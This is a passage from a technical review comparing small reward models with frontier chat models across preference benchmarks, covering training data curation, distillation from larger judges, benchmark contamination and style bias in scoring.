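On PPE's test of ranking the 20 chat models, GPT-4o's ranking correlates at 0.96 with the human ranking, and Athene-RM-8B's at 0.91. An early Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed with 56.6% of the votes, less often than the rule of picking the longer answer did, yet its ranking correlated at 0.95 with the human one.

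Within a year, small models overtook GPT-4o in how often they agreed with the votes. Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 agrees with 70.6% of them and a 3-billion-parameter model with 69.1%. The lead of 2.9 points over GPT-4o is again much larger than chance would explain. But it compares a 2025 reward model with a 2024 chat model, so it shows how much small models have improved without showing how they compare with newer chat models.

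### Mathematics, code and hard reasoning

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed breakdown of results on RM-Bench. Its model, a trained judge built on Qwen3-8B, picks an answer in a single step and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low. The table compares this model with an early Skywork scalar model and two chat models.

| RM-Bench | Skywork 8B, 2024 (scalar) | Wu and colleagues' 8B judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
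|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.5 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| Math | 60.6 | 89.2 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Code | 54.5 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Easy comparisons | 89.0 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Hard comparisons | 46.6 | 87.0 | 58.7 | 64.7 |
| Average | 70.1 | 87.9 | 72.5 | 75.2 |

The scalar model beats both chat models on safety and on easy comparisons, where the right answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. It loses on mathematics, code and hard comparisons. The trained judge, which can reason before it decides, beats both chat models in every row. Neither chat model belongs to the later generation that reasons at length before answering.

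Whether a small reward model beats a frontier chat model also depends on which published score is used for the chat model. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 74.4 on RM-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 61.0 in the table by Wu and colleagues, which puts the Skywork model 13 points ahead, but 74.5 in the table by Liu and colleagues, which makes the two about equal.

JudgeBench is more informative about reasoning models. Wu and colleagues report 73.0 for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 70.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. These scores are averaged differently, since o3-mini's gives each of the four subjects equal weight, while the 8B judge's is close to the share of all verdicts that were right. The next table shows both averages, with the chat models' scores by pair and the 8B judge's average by subject calculated from the subject scores.

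| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Average by subject | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B trained judge | 62.9 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, no setting given | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 70.3 | 65.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
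| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

When both models are scored with the same average, the 8B judge's lead over the first o3-mini entry grows from 2.7 points to between 5.7 and 7.3. But that entry is the lowest-scoring of the four for o3-mini. At medium or high effort, o3-mini beats the 8B judge on either average, mostly because it scores higher on reasoning and coding.

The scoring rule may also favor the small judge. Wu and colleagues report right and wrong verdicts that add up to 700, two for each of the 350 pairs. This suggests that they scored each answer order separately, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's usual rule of giving credit only when both verdicts are right. The difference could be large enough to eliminate the lead over o3-mini at low effort, and perhaps the larger lead over the first entry.

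Whether a small model beats GPT-4o can depend on how scores are averaged. The text of *Diffusion Reward Models* says its main 8-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench. The model scores 58.6, while GPT-4o scores 56.6 averaged by pair and 59.8 averaged by subject. The paper's main table uses the 59.8 figure. The small model trails Claude, which scores about 64 or 65 on either average.

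When Wu and colleagues made the 8B judge always write out its reasoning instead of answering in a single step, its score rose from 58.6 to 77.6 on reasoning and from 67.9 to 81.0 on coding. Its score on knowledge questions stayed at about 62, probably because written reasoning can reveal a faulty step in an argument but can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

Small reward models trail newer chat models by a wide margin on JudgeBench. In Li and colleagues' study, the Qwen3-based Skywork model scored 22 points below GPT-6 Astra, a gap of nearly eight standard errors.

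### Long answers

Most benchmark answers are at most a few hundred words long. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens, roughly 2,000 words. In four of the five task types, the model picks the best of four answers. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it chooses between a right and a wrong solution.

| Model | Questions | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
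|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' 8B model | 54.0 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
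| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

The Skywork model that led Claude Opus 4 by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2 trails it here by 2.9 points and trails GPT-4.1 by 3.1. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same series has the highest score in the table. However, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first four rows are effectively tied.

The scores listed for the two Skywork models may contain errors. Averaging the five task scores, weighted by number of prompts, reproduces the chat models' overall scores but not the Skywork models', which would be about 75.5 and 72.9. Both Skywork models also score about 30 points higher than the others on questions, and lower than the others on retrieved documents. Swapped columns would explain most of this pattern. Huang and colleagues also list the 8B model's RewardBench 2 score as 74.5, almost ten points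 below the published 84.1. Even with the recalculated overall score of 72.9, the 8B model would remain slightly behind GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

The reasoning scores are more reliable because a program checked the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90.2 on reasoning, 18.5 points above the 8B Skywork model. But on writing, the 8B model trained by Malik and colleagues matches GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data for writing and the other three subjective tasks, so those scores measure agreement with chat models' preferences.

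Small trained judges did much worse than GPT-4.1 when Huang and colleagues had them pick the best of four answers in the subjective tasks. Selene-1-Mini, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 57.3, against about 73 for GPT-4.1. Skywork-Critic, which is the same size, scored 25.1, about the same as guessing, because 69% of its replies were unusable. Developers had trained these judges to compare two answers, and they often failed to follow the format for four.

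Scalar models do have one advantage on long text. Huang and colleagues placed a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths. The position of the error affected the accuracy of both scalar models and models that write out their verdicts. The length of the answer also affected the models that write out their verdicts, but it had little effect on scalar models.

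### One user's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, the chosen answer meets the criteria of the person who asked, and the rejected one does not address them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but rated the chosen ones slightly higher.

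| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 | 67.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash leads in all three domains, but it also wrote every answer in the benchmark. The best small model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, is level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. InternLM2-7B-Reward beats GPT-5.1 in all three domains, but by less than a point in arts and lifestyle. It gets 100 more pairs right than GPT-5.1 overall, 88 of them in society.

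InternLM2-7B-Reward outperforms the leading Skywork model on this benchmark, even though it scores only 53.4 on RewardBench 2, about 31 points lower than the Skywork model. A high RewardBench 2 score is therefore a poor predictor of performance on this benchmark.

In the benchmark's main comparison, Ma and colleagues did not show the models any information about the user, because most reward models have never been trained to use it. The models saw only the question, so they couldn't know what a particular person wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute scores above 50% to overlap between personal criteria and qualities that most people like. The results are therefore weak evidence about which type of model would adapt better to a user it knew something about.

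### Which results have aged

Every chat model in these comparisons, apart from those in Li and colleagues' study, now has a stronger successor from the same company.

| Task | Small models compared with chat models | Chat models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic and declining unsafe requests | Best small model ahead by 7 to 18 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 (2025) |
| Predicting people's votes | Behind in 2024, best small model ahead by 3 points in 2025 | GPT-4o (2024) |
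| Mathematics and hard reasoning | Best small models ahead of GPT-4o, but behind strong reasoning models by 12 to 22 points | GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra (2024–2026) |
| Judging long answers | Roughly level on writing, behind on reasoning | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
| Matching one user's criteria | Behind Gemini, level with Claude, ahead of GPT | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 (2025–2026) |

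Small reward models' losses on reasoning are the least likely to have reversed, because chat models have improved most there. It is harder to judge whether small reward models still lead on RewardBench 2, because Li and colleagues tested only 100 of its prompts, too few to show whether the Qwen3-based Skywork model or GPT-6 Astra is better.

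## What lets a small model score so highly?

A small reward model can score highly because ranking finished answers requires only some of the abilities needed to write them. Developers also train it for this task on tens of thousands to millions of preference pairs, and most benchmarks contain such pairs too. An 8-billion-parameter model still stores fewer facts and solves fewer hard problems than a frontier chat model.

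### A narrower task

A model can reject the off-topic answers in RewardBench 2's Focus domain by comparing them with the prompt, without knowing much about the subject. But judging a mathematical solution can take almost as much work as producing one.

If specialization explains the high scores, small models should do best where the text contains the evidence and worst where the judge has to supply knowledge or reasoning. The leading Skywork model fits this pattern, scoring 18 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Focus and 12 points lower on Math.

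A more direct test is to score the same model before and after training it to judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using two open reasoning models and seven preference tests. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 52.1 to 63.4 and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 66.7 to 73.0. (The paper prints 64.8 for the smaller trained model, but that model's seven scores average 63.4.) The larger model ended up about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.3) and slightly below GPT-5 (74.6). Gains can be much smaller on unfamiliar material, such as *LegalRewardBench*, where training added only about two and a half points.

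Very small models can compete with much larger ones on narrow tasks. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained models with as few as 400 million parameters that rivaled models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety pairs. They were weaker on conversation, and Pan found it hard to make one tiny model good at everything.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested CometKiwi on difficult pairs from the multilingual version of RewardBench. CometKiwi is a 2022 model with 550 million parameters, built only to rate translations.

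| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 |
| English to German | 68 | 61 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 |

The scores are all whole percentages, which would fit test sets of about 100 pairs. On sets that small, CometKiwi's leads of six and seven points are only about one standard error. The results show that a tiny specialized model can score about as well as GPT-4o in some translation directions, but they don't show that it is better.

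Gehrmann's other experiment used 7,793 summaries that people had checked for claims not supported by the original article. mT5-XXL, fine-tuned on ratings from the same collection, correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59. The best of the chat models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.50. mT5-XXL has 13 billion parameters, so it is not small. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. The two chat models may therefore have applied a shared standard that differed from the raters'. Specialized training partly teaches a model how a particular group of raters applies its instructions. This helps the model predict those raters' verdicts, but it may not carry over to other people.

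### What the starting model and the data contribute

Malik and colleagues' 120 reward models help separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination of the two.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised training only) | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
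| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Training on the Skywork data gave slightly higher scores than training on the Tulu data, even though Skywork has 80,000 pairs and Tulu has 270,000. Combining them helped because the Tulu data do better on Factuality and the Skywork data do better on Safety and Focus. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Skywork data gave 92.3 on Focus and the Tulu data gave 76.2. The version trained on both came within three points of the better result in all three domains.

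The labels determine which answers the model learns to favor. When Malik and colleagues reversed the labels in the Tulu data, one reward model scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing. Two models trained with the same settings on the correct labels scored about 60.

Math scores depend more on the starting model. Trained on both the Tulu and Skywork preference data, Qwen 2.5 7B scores 71.6 on Math, about ten points above Llama 3.1 8B and about level with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scores 69.9. The choice of preference data has no consistent effect. Llama 3.1 8B scores 63.9 with the Tulu data, 66.7 with the Skywork data and 61.7 with both.

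A small reward model also gets some of its skill from the starting model's earlier training as a chat model. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training, scores 64.9, about eight points lower than one built on the Instruct version. For Qwen, the difference is five points.

### How people and models curated the Skywork data

To train the leading Skywork model, Liu and colleagues gathered a much larger collection of about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs included prompts or answers written by language models. Many of the labels were unreliable, so the main task was to find out which ones to trust.

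The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs.

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it.
2. Human annotators corrected these descriptions for a subset of pairs and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult chat models but made the final decision themselves.
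3. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tested it on the pairs labeled by people.
4. They searched the remaining pool for pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult.
5. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model voted several times, and the results were then combined across models.

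In step 4, the number of similar pairs depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

number retrieved = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each pair the model got wrong led to eight new pairs. A correct choice at p = 0.6 led to four, and a correct choice at p = 0.9 led to one.

The second stage used no human labor. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model only on the human-labeled pairs. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. This left 26 million pairs for training. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the process had kept.

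Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. These labels make up less than 1% of the final collection, but they had a large effect. In a test on an earlier version of the data, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 with no curation, 74.2 with filtering by models alone and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised the human-guided score to 83.0.

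Human annotators improved the reward model more when they had more information and tools. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the written descriptions, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and chat models.

The finished models were all trained on the same 26 million pairs, so differences between them come mainly from the starting model. The table gives the average over seven tests, followed by scores in four RewardBench 2 domains.

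| Starting model | Seven-test average | Factuality | Math | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 88.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 89.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 96.0 | 67.7 |
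| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters almost solve Focus, which would make sense if spotting an off-topic answer takes little knowledge. Factuality scores keep improving with model size. The Llama 8B model scores 6.5 points higher on average than the Qwen3 8B model, and their shared training data can't explain the difference.

Comparing reward models built on the same starting model helps show what the data added. Liu and colleagues' reward model built on Gemma 2 2B averages 74.0, while another team's averages 65.8. Some of this eight-point difference may come from the training method, but Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so better data is the more likely cause.

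### Other kinds of feedback

Developers can also get training data from ordinary chatbot use. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from WildChat, where a user's next message sometimes reveals whether the last answer was good. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 17% expressed dissatisfaction and 1% approval, while the other 82% gave no clear feedback. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort the messages, and this produced a set of 186,000 answers rated from 1 to 4.

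The reward model learns from these ratings without any preference pairs. It estimates the probability that an answer's rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

| Test | WildReward 4B | WildReward 8B | Nemotron 70B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
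| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0 | 83.5 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.6 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| PPE, human votes | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 86.0 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Both small models beat the 70-billion-parameter models by a wide margin on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. The starting model may matter as much, since WildReward builds on Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama models that the larger models build on. Skywork's reward models built on Qwen3 4B and 8B were trained on very different data, but their scores on these comparisons, 67.9 and 70.1, are almost the same as WildReward's.

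A tiny share of the labels can have a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 ratings that reflected such complaints. With the corrections, the 4B model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

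A preference label doesn't record why one answer is better. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned annotators' written comments into yes-or-no judgments on named qualities, such as clarity or accuracy. Of about 1.2 million judgments, they kept roughly 100,000 on which the annotators' comments agreed. Reward models trained on these judgments outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. The scalar models in this comparison had around 70 billion parameters, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of explicit criteria than for the ability of small models.

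### How scalar models and trained judges scale

In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, scalar models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than trained judges of the same size. Three scalar models averaged between 65.7 and 68.7 across the study's seven tests, while three trained judges averaged between 57.6 and 63.4. One likely reason is that a trained judge has to write a sound critique before it decides, which is hard for a small model.

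| Model | 7 or 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |
| RM-R1 (trained judge) | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RRM (trained judge) | 59.0 | 70.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues' trained judge | 63.4 | 73.0 | – |
| Same starting models, not trained to judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |

The trained judges gained 10 to 13 points from the smaller size to the larger, while the best scalar result rose by only about three. Wang and colleagues conclude that trained judges scale better. But the starting models gained 14.6 points without any training as judges, so most of the improvement seems to come from the larger model's general ability.

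The scalar comparison includes only one 70-billion-parameter model, which came from a different team, but Malik and colleagues found similar results in a more controlled comparison. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B added 3.3 points on RewardBench 2. The larger model gained 7 points on Factuality, 8 on Math and 12 on Ties, but lost 4 on Focus. Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings at 70 billion parameters, so their comparison may understate the benefit of size. The Skywork results show that size clearly matters for scalar models too below 8 billion parameters.

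Better training can also outweigh size in trained judges. In *R3* (2025), scores generally rose with size, but a 4-billion-parameter judge beat an older 32-billion-parameter one on yes-or-no verdicts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measured how a judge's size affects a policy with 4 billion parameters, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. When the judges answered without reasoning, each doubling in their size added about 136 Elo points to the policy's rating. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 69% of comparisons against the policy from a judge half the size. Judges that reasoned first also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the largest.

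### Learning from a larger model's judgments

A small model can outscore the chat model that labeled its training data, because training on many labels can average out random mistakes. Suppose a chat model picks the better answer 80% of the time and its errors are random. The score gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is then

log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

in favor of the better answer. The wrong labels make the gap smaller but don't reverse it. With enough examples, a small model could in principle rank every pair correctly, although its teacher is still wrong on one pair in five.

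Systematic mistakes don't average out. If 8 of the teacher's 20 errors per 100 pairs came from a fixed preference for confident wording, the small model would learn that preference too, so its accuracy would be at most 92%.

Some of the small model's lead may also come from a test format that is harder for its teacher. The teacher labels training data by comparing two answers, but on RewardBench 2 it has to choose among four or rate each one separately, and separate ratings often tie.

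Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B model, trained only on GPT-4o's labels in the Tulu data, scores 69.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with GPT-4o's 64.9 in Liu and colleagues' table. The gap is about two and a half standard errors. But the labels alone were not enough to beat GPT-4o, since four other starting models of similar size, trained on the same labels, score slightly below it, between 62.0 and 63.7.

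Liu and colleagues compared their Llama 8B reward model with an ensemble that combined the votes of all the language models that had labeled their data. Across the seven benchmarks, the ensemble averaged 86.0 and the reward model averaged 85.8. The reward model was ahead by 1 to 4 points on five of them, but 6 points behind on PPE's correctness pairs and 8 behind on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the answer. If leaked test questions don't explain the result, the small model had learned most of what a group of much larger models could contribute, except for some of their problem-solving.

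A model that perfectly copied its teacher's verdicts would get the same score as the teacher. To show that a higher score reflects better judgment, a tester would have to give the teacher the same pairs in the format it used for labeling, with correct answers decided by people or a program. The most useful pairs would be those the teacher gets wrong every time, whichever answer comes first. A model that only imitates the teacher would get nearly all of these wrong too, while one with some independent skill would get a fair number right.

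On held-out pairs, Liu and colleagues' Llama 8B model matched human labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which had helped to label the training data. This is good evidence that the small model did more than copy those two. However, if the human annotators used the same guidelines as for the training data, part of its lead may come from training on labels that followed those guidelines.

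Because a judge chooses between only two answers, it can reach a correct verdict through poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to compare judges' written critiques with human ones. In a small trial, Gemini's assessments matched human ones on 45 of 49 critiques. Among correct verdicts, the critique missed the main point or was wrong in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter judge for critiques that resembled human ones, as well as for correct verdicts, raised its average accuracy from 61.6 to 63.4. Scalar models write no critiques, so testers have to infer what they respond to by changing the answers and seeing how the scores change.

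## How much of a score can come from leaked data, style cues or faulty labels?

A reward model may earn part of its score for reasons other than good judgment, such as having test questions in its training data or favoring long answers. Much of the evidence concerns the Skywork models, because they have often led the rankings.

### Test questions in the training data

The first Skywork-Reward models, released in September 2024, were trained on prompts that also appeared in RewardBench, where the larger model ranked first. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe assembling about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources. Almost three quarters came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which chat models write both the questions and the answers. To get a question, the Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation, and the model writes something a user might ask.

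Some of these supposedly new questions were already in RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, the lead author of RewardBench, reported the overlap on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. For example, both datasets contain the same request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Llama 3.1 405B generated the affected part, Magpie Ultra. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, which would explain why the model reproduced them.

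Lambert's script flags two prompts that share at least seven consecutive words. It flagged 673 RewardBench prompts, or up to 23% of the benchmark. The share could be lower because the script checks each data source separately and can count a prompt more than once. Of the matches, 233 are in mathematics and 297 are in code.

Skywork says the cleaned dataset, version 0.2, omits 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. The same script still finds matches for 460 RewardBench prompts, but the number of matching training prompts falls from 5,402 to 445. Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned data.

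| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, original | 92.5 | 73.1 |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| Skywork 27B, original | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 |

After cleaning, scores on RewardBench rose by about half a point, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original scores. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts were new, they fell slightly. All four changes are small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining pair with a match, and the results hardly changed.

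One likely reason is that the leak exposed the test's prompts but not its answers or labels. A reward model might still have benefited from having memorized solutions to math problems, but scores in the Reasoning section, which contains most of the matches, rose after the cleaning, from 96.2 to 96.7 for the smaller model and from 96.1 to 98.1 for the larger.

Other training sets overlap with RewardBench even more. The popular Preference 700K collection has 15,349 matching prompts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.9 on RewardBench after training on Preference 700K, but 92.5 after training on the original Skywork data, so the amount of overlap doesn't explain which model did better.

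### Leaks that a word search would miss

Leakage is harder to rule out for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They then looked for matches as short as five words, in answers as well as prompts, and used a large Qwen model to filter out common phrases. They found no further contamination.

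Such a search can't catch a reworded question. "How many degrees are in angle B?" and "Find the size of angle B" mean the same thing but share no five-word run. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can also hide a match.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) reports an indirect test. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the final answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters. The answers still stated their chosen option, so a reward model that judged their content should have kept about the same benchmark score. A large drop would suggest that the reward model had adapted to JudgeBench's format.

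| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After the edit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, first version (2024) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B, v0.2 (2024) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| V2, Llama 8B (2025) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M variant (2025) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |

The first model in the table came out a month before JudgeBench, so it can't have adapted to the benchmark. It still lost 5.5 points, which suggests that the edit itself lowers scores by about that much. By this standard, the V2 Llama model that leads RewardBench 2 shows no sign of overfitting.

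The last model is an experimental variant whose training data also included discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It lost 21 of the 154 pairs, three times as many as the standard V2 Llama model, and ended up with a lower score. This is a good reason to distrust the variant's JudgeBench score, but the test covers only one small set of questions, and Wang says it doesn't prove contamination.

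RewardBench 2 is a better test of the V2 models than the older benchmarks because most of its prompts had never been public and it appeared only about a month before the models did. The standard V2 Llama model scores ten points higher than the best earlier model of its size in the published table. Direct leakage is unlikely to explain a lead that large, though the Safety prompts came from a public dataset.

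Wang also worries that teams have an incentive to withhold their training data, since a team that publishes only its finished model avoids having its data checked for leaks and may score higher than a team that publishes both. Wang suggests labeling models on leaderboards by how much their developers disclose, and keeping the test data for some benchmarks private.

### Tuning to a benchmark

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without any leak, by repeatedly choosing the data and settings that raise the model's score. Liu and colleagues, who built the first Skywork reward models, compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench results. After they filtered the data further, their models scored 95.5 and 96.8, but they held these versions back. They couldn't tell whether the higher scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

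Malik and colleagues call such tuning "metric capture". They say it may be one reason why scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other teams' models than for their own, which they had not chosen by RewardBench score.

Liu and colleagues report scores for 14 older reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages for the seven that score above 90 on RewardBench and the seven that score below, with two V2 models for comparison. The last column averages scores on RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two parts of PPE.

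| Models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older models below 90 | 85.0 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Seven older models above 90 | 92.4 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

The older models above 90 lead the others by 7 points on RewardBench and 11 on RewardBench 2, but by only half a point on the other five tests. Memorized prompts can't explain the lead on RewardBench 2, since most of its prompts were new. These models seem to have learned something that both versions of RewardBench reward and the other tests mostly don't. It may be a real skill, such as noticing that an answer is off topic, but it is narrower than judging overall quality.

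The seven models above 90 are not independent evidence. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data. The V2 models do much better on all the tests, so tuning to RewardBench alone can't account for their scores.

### Length and formatting

RM-Bench measures the effect of style by pairing right and wrong answers that differ in length and formatting. An early Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score in Liu and colleagues' 2024 results. It chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

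In mathematics and code, style affected the model's scores more than correctness did. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A reward model that prefers rich formatting scores higher on any benchmark where the better answers also look more polished. The early Skywork model gained 14 points when style favored the right answer. Length alone probably didn't help the model on RewardBench, where the right answer is slightly more often the shorter one.

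Newer models depend less on style. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where style favors the right answer, and on its hard ones. The figures for the two chat models come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron 70B | 92.2 | 47.8 | 44.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 58.7 | 24.7 |
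| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.1 | 64.7 | 18.4 |
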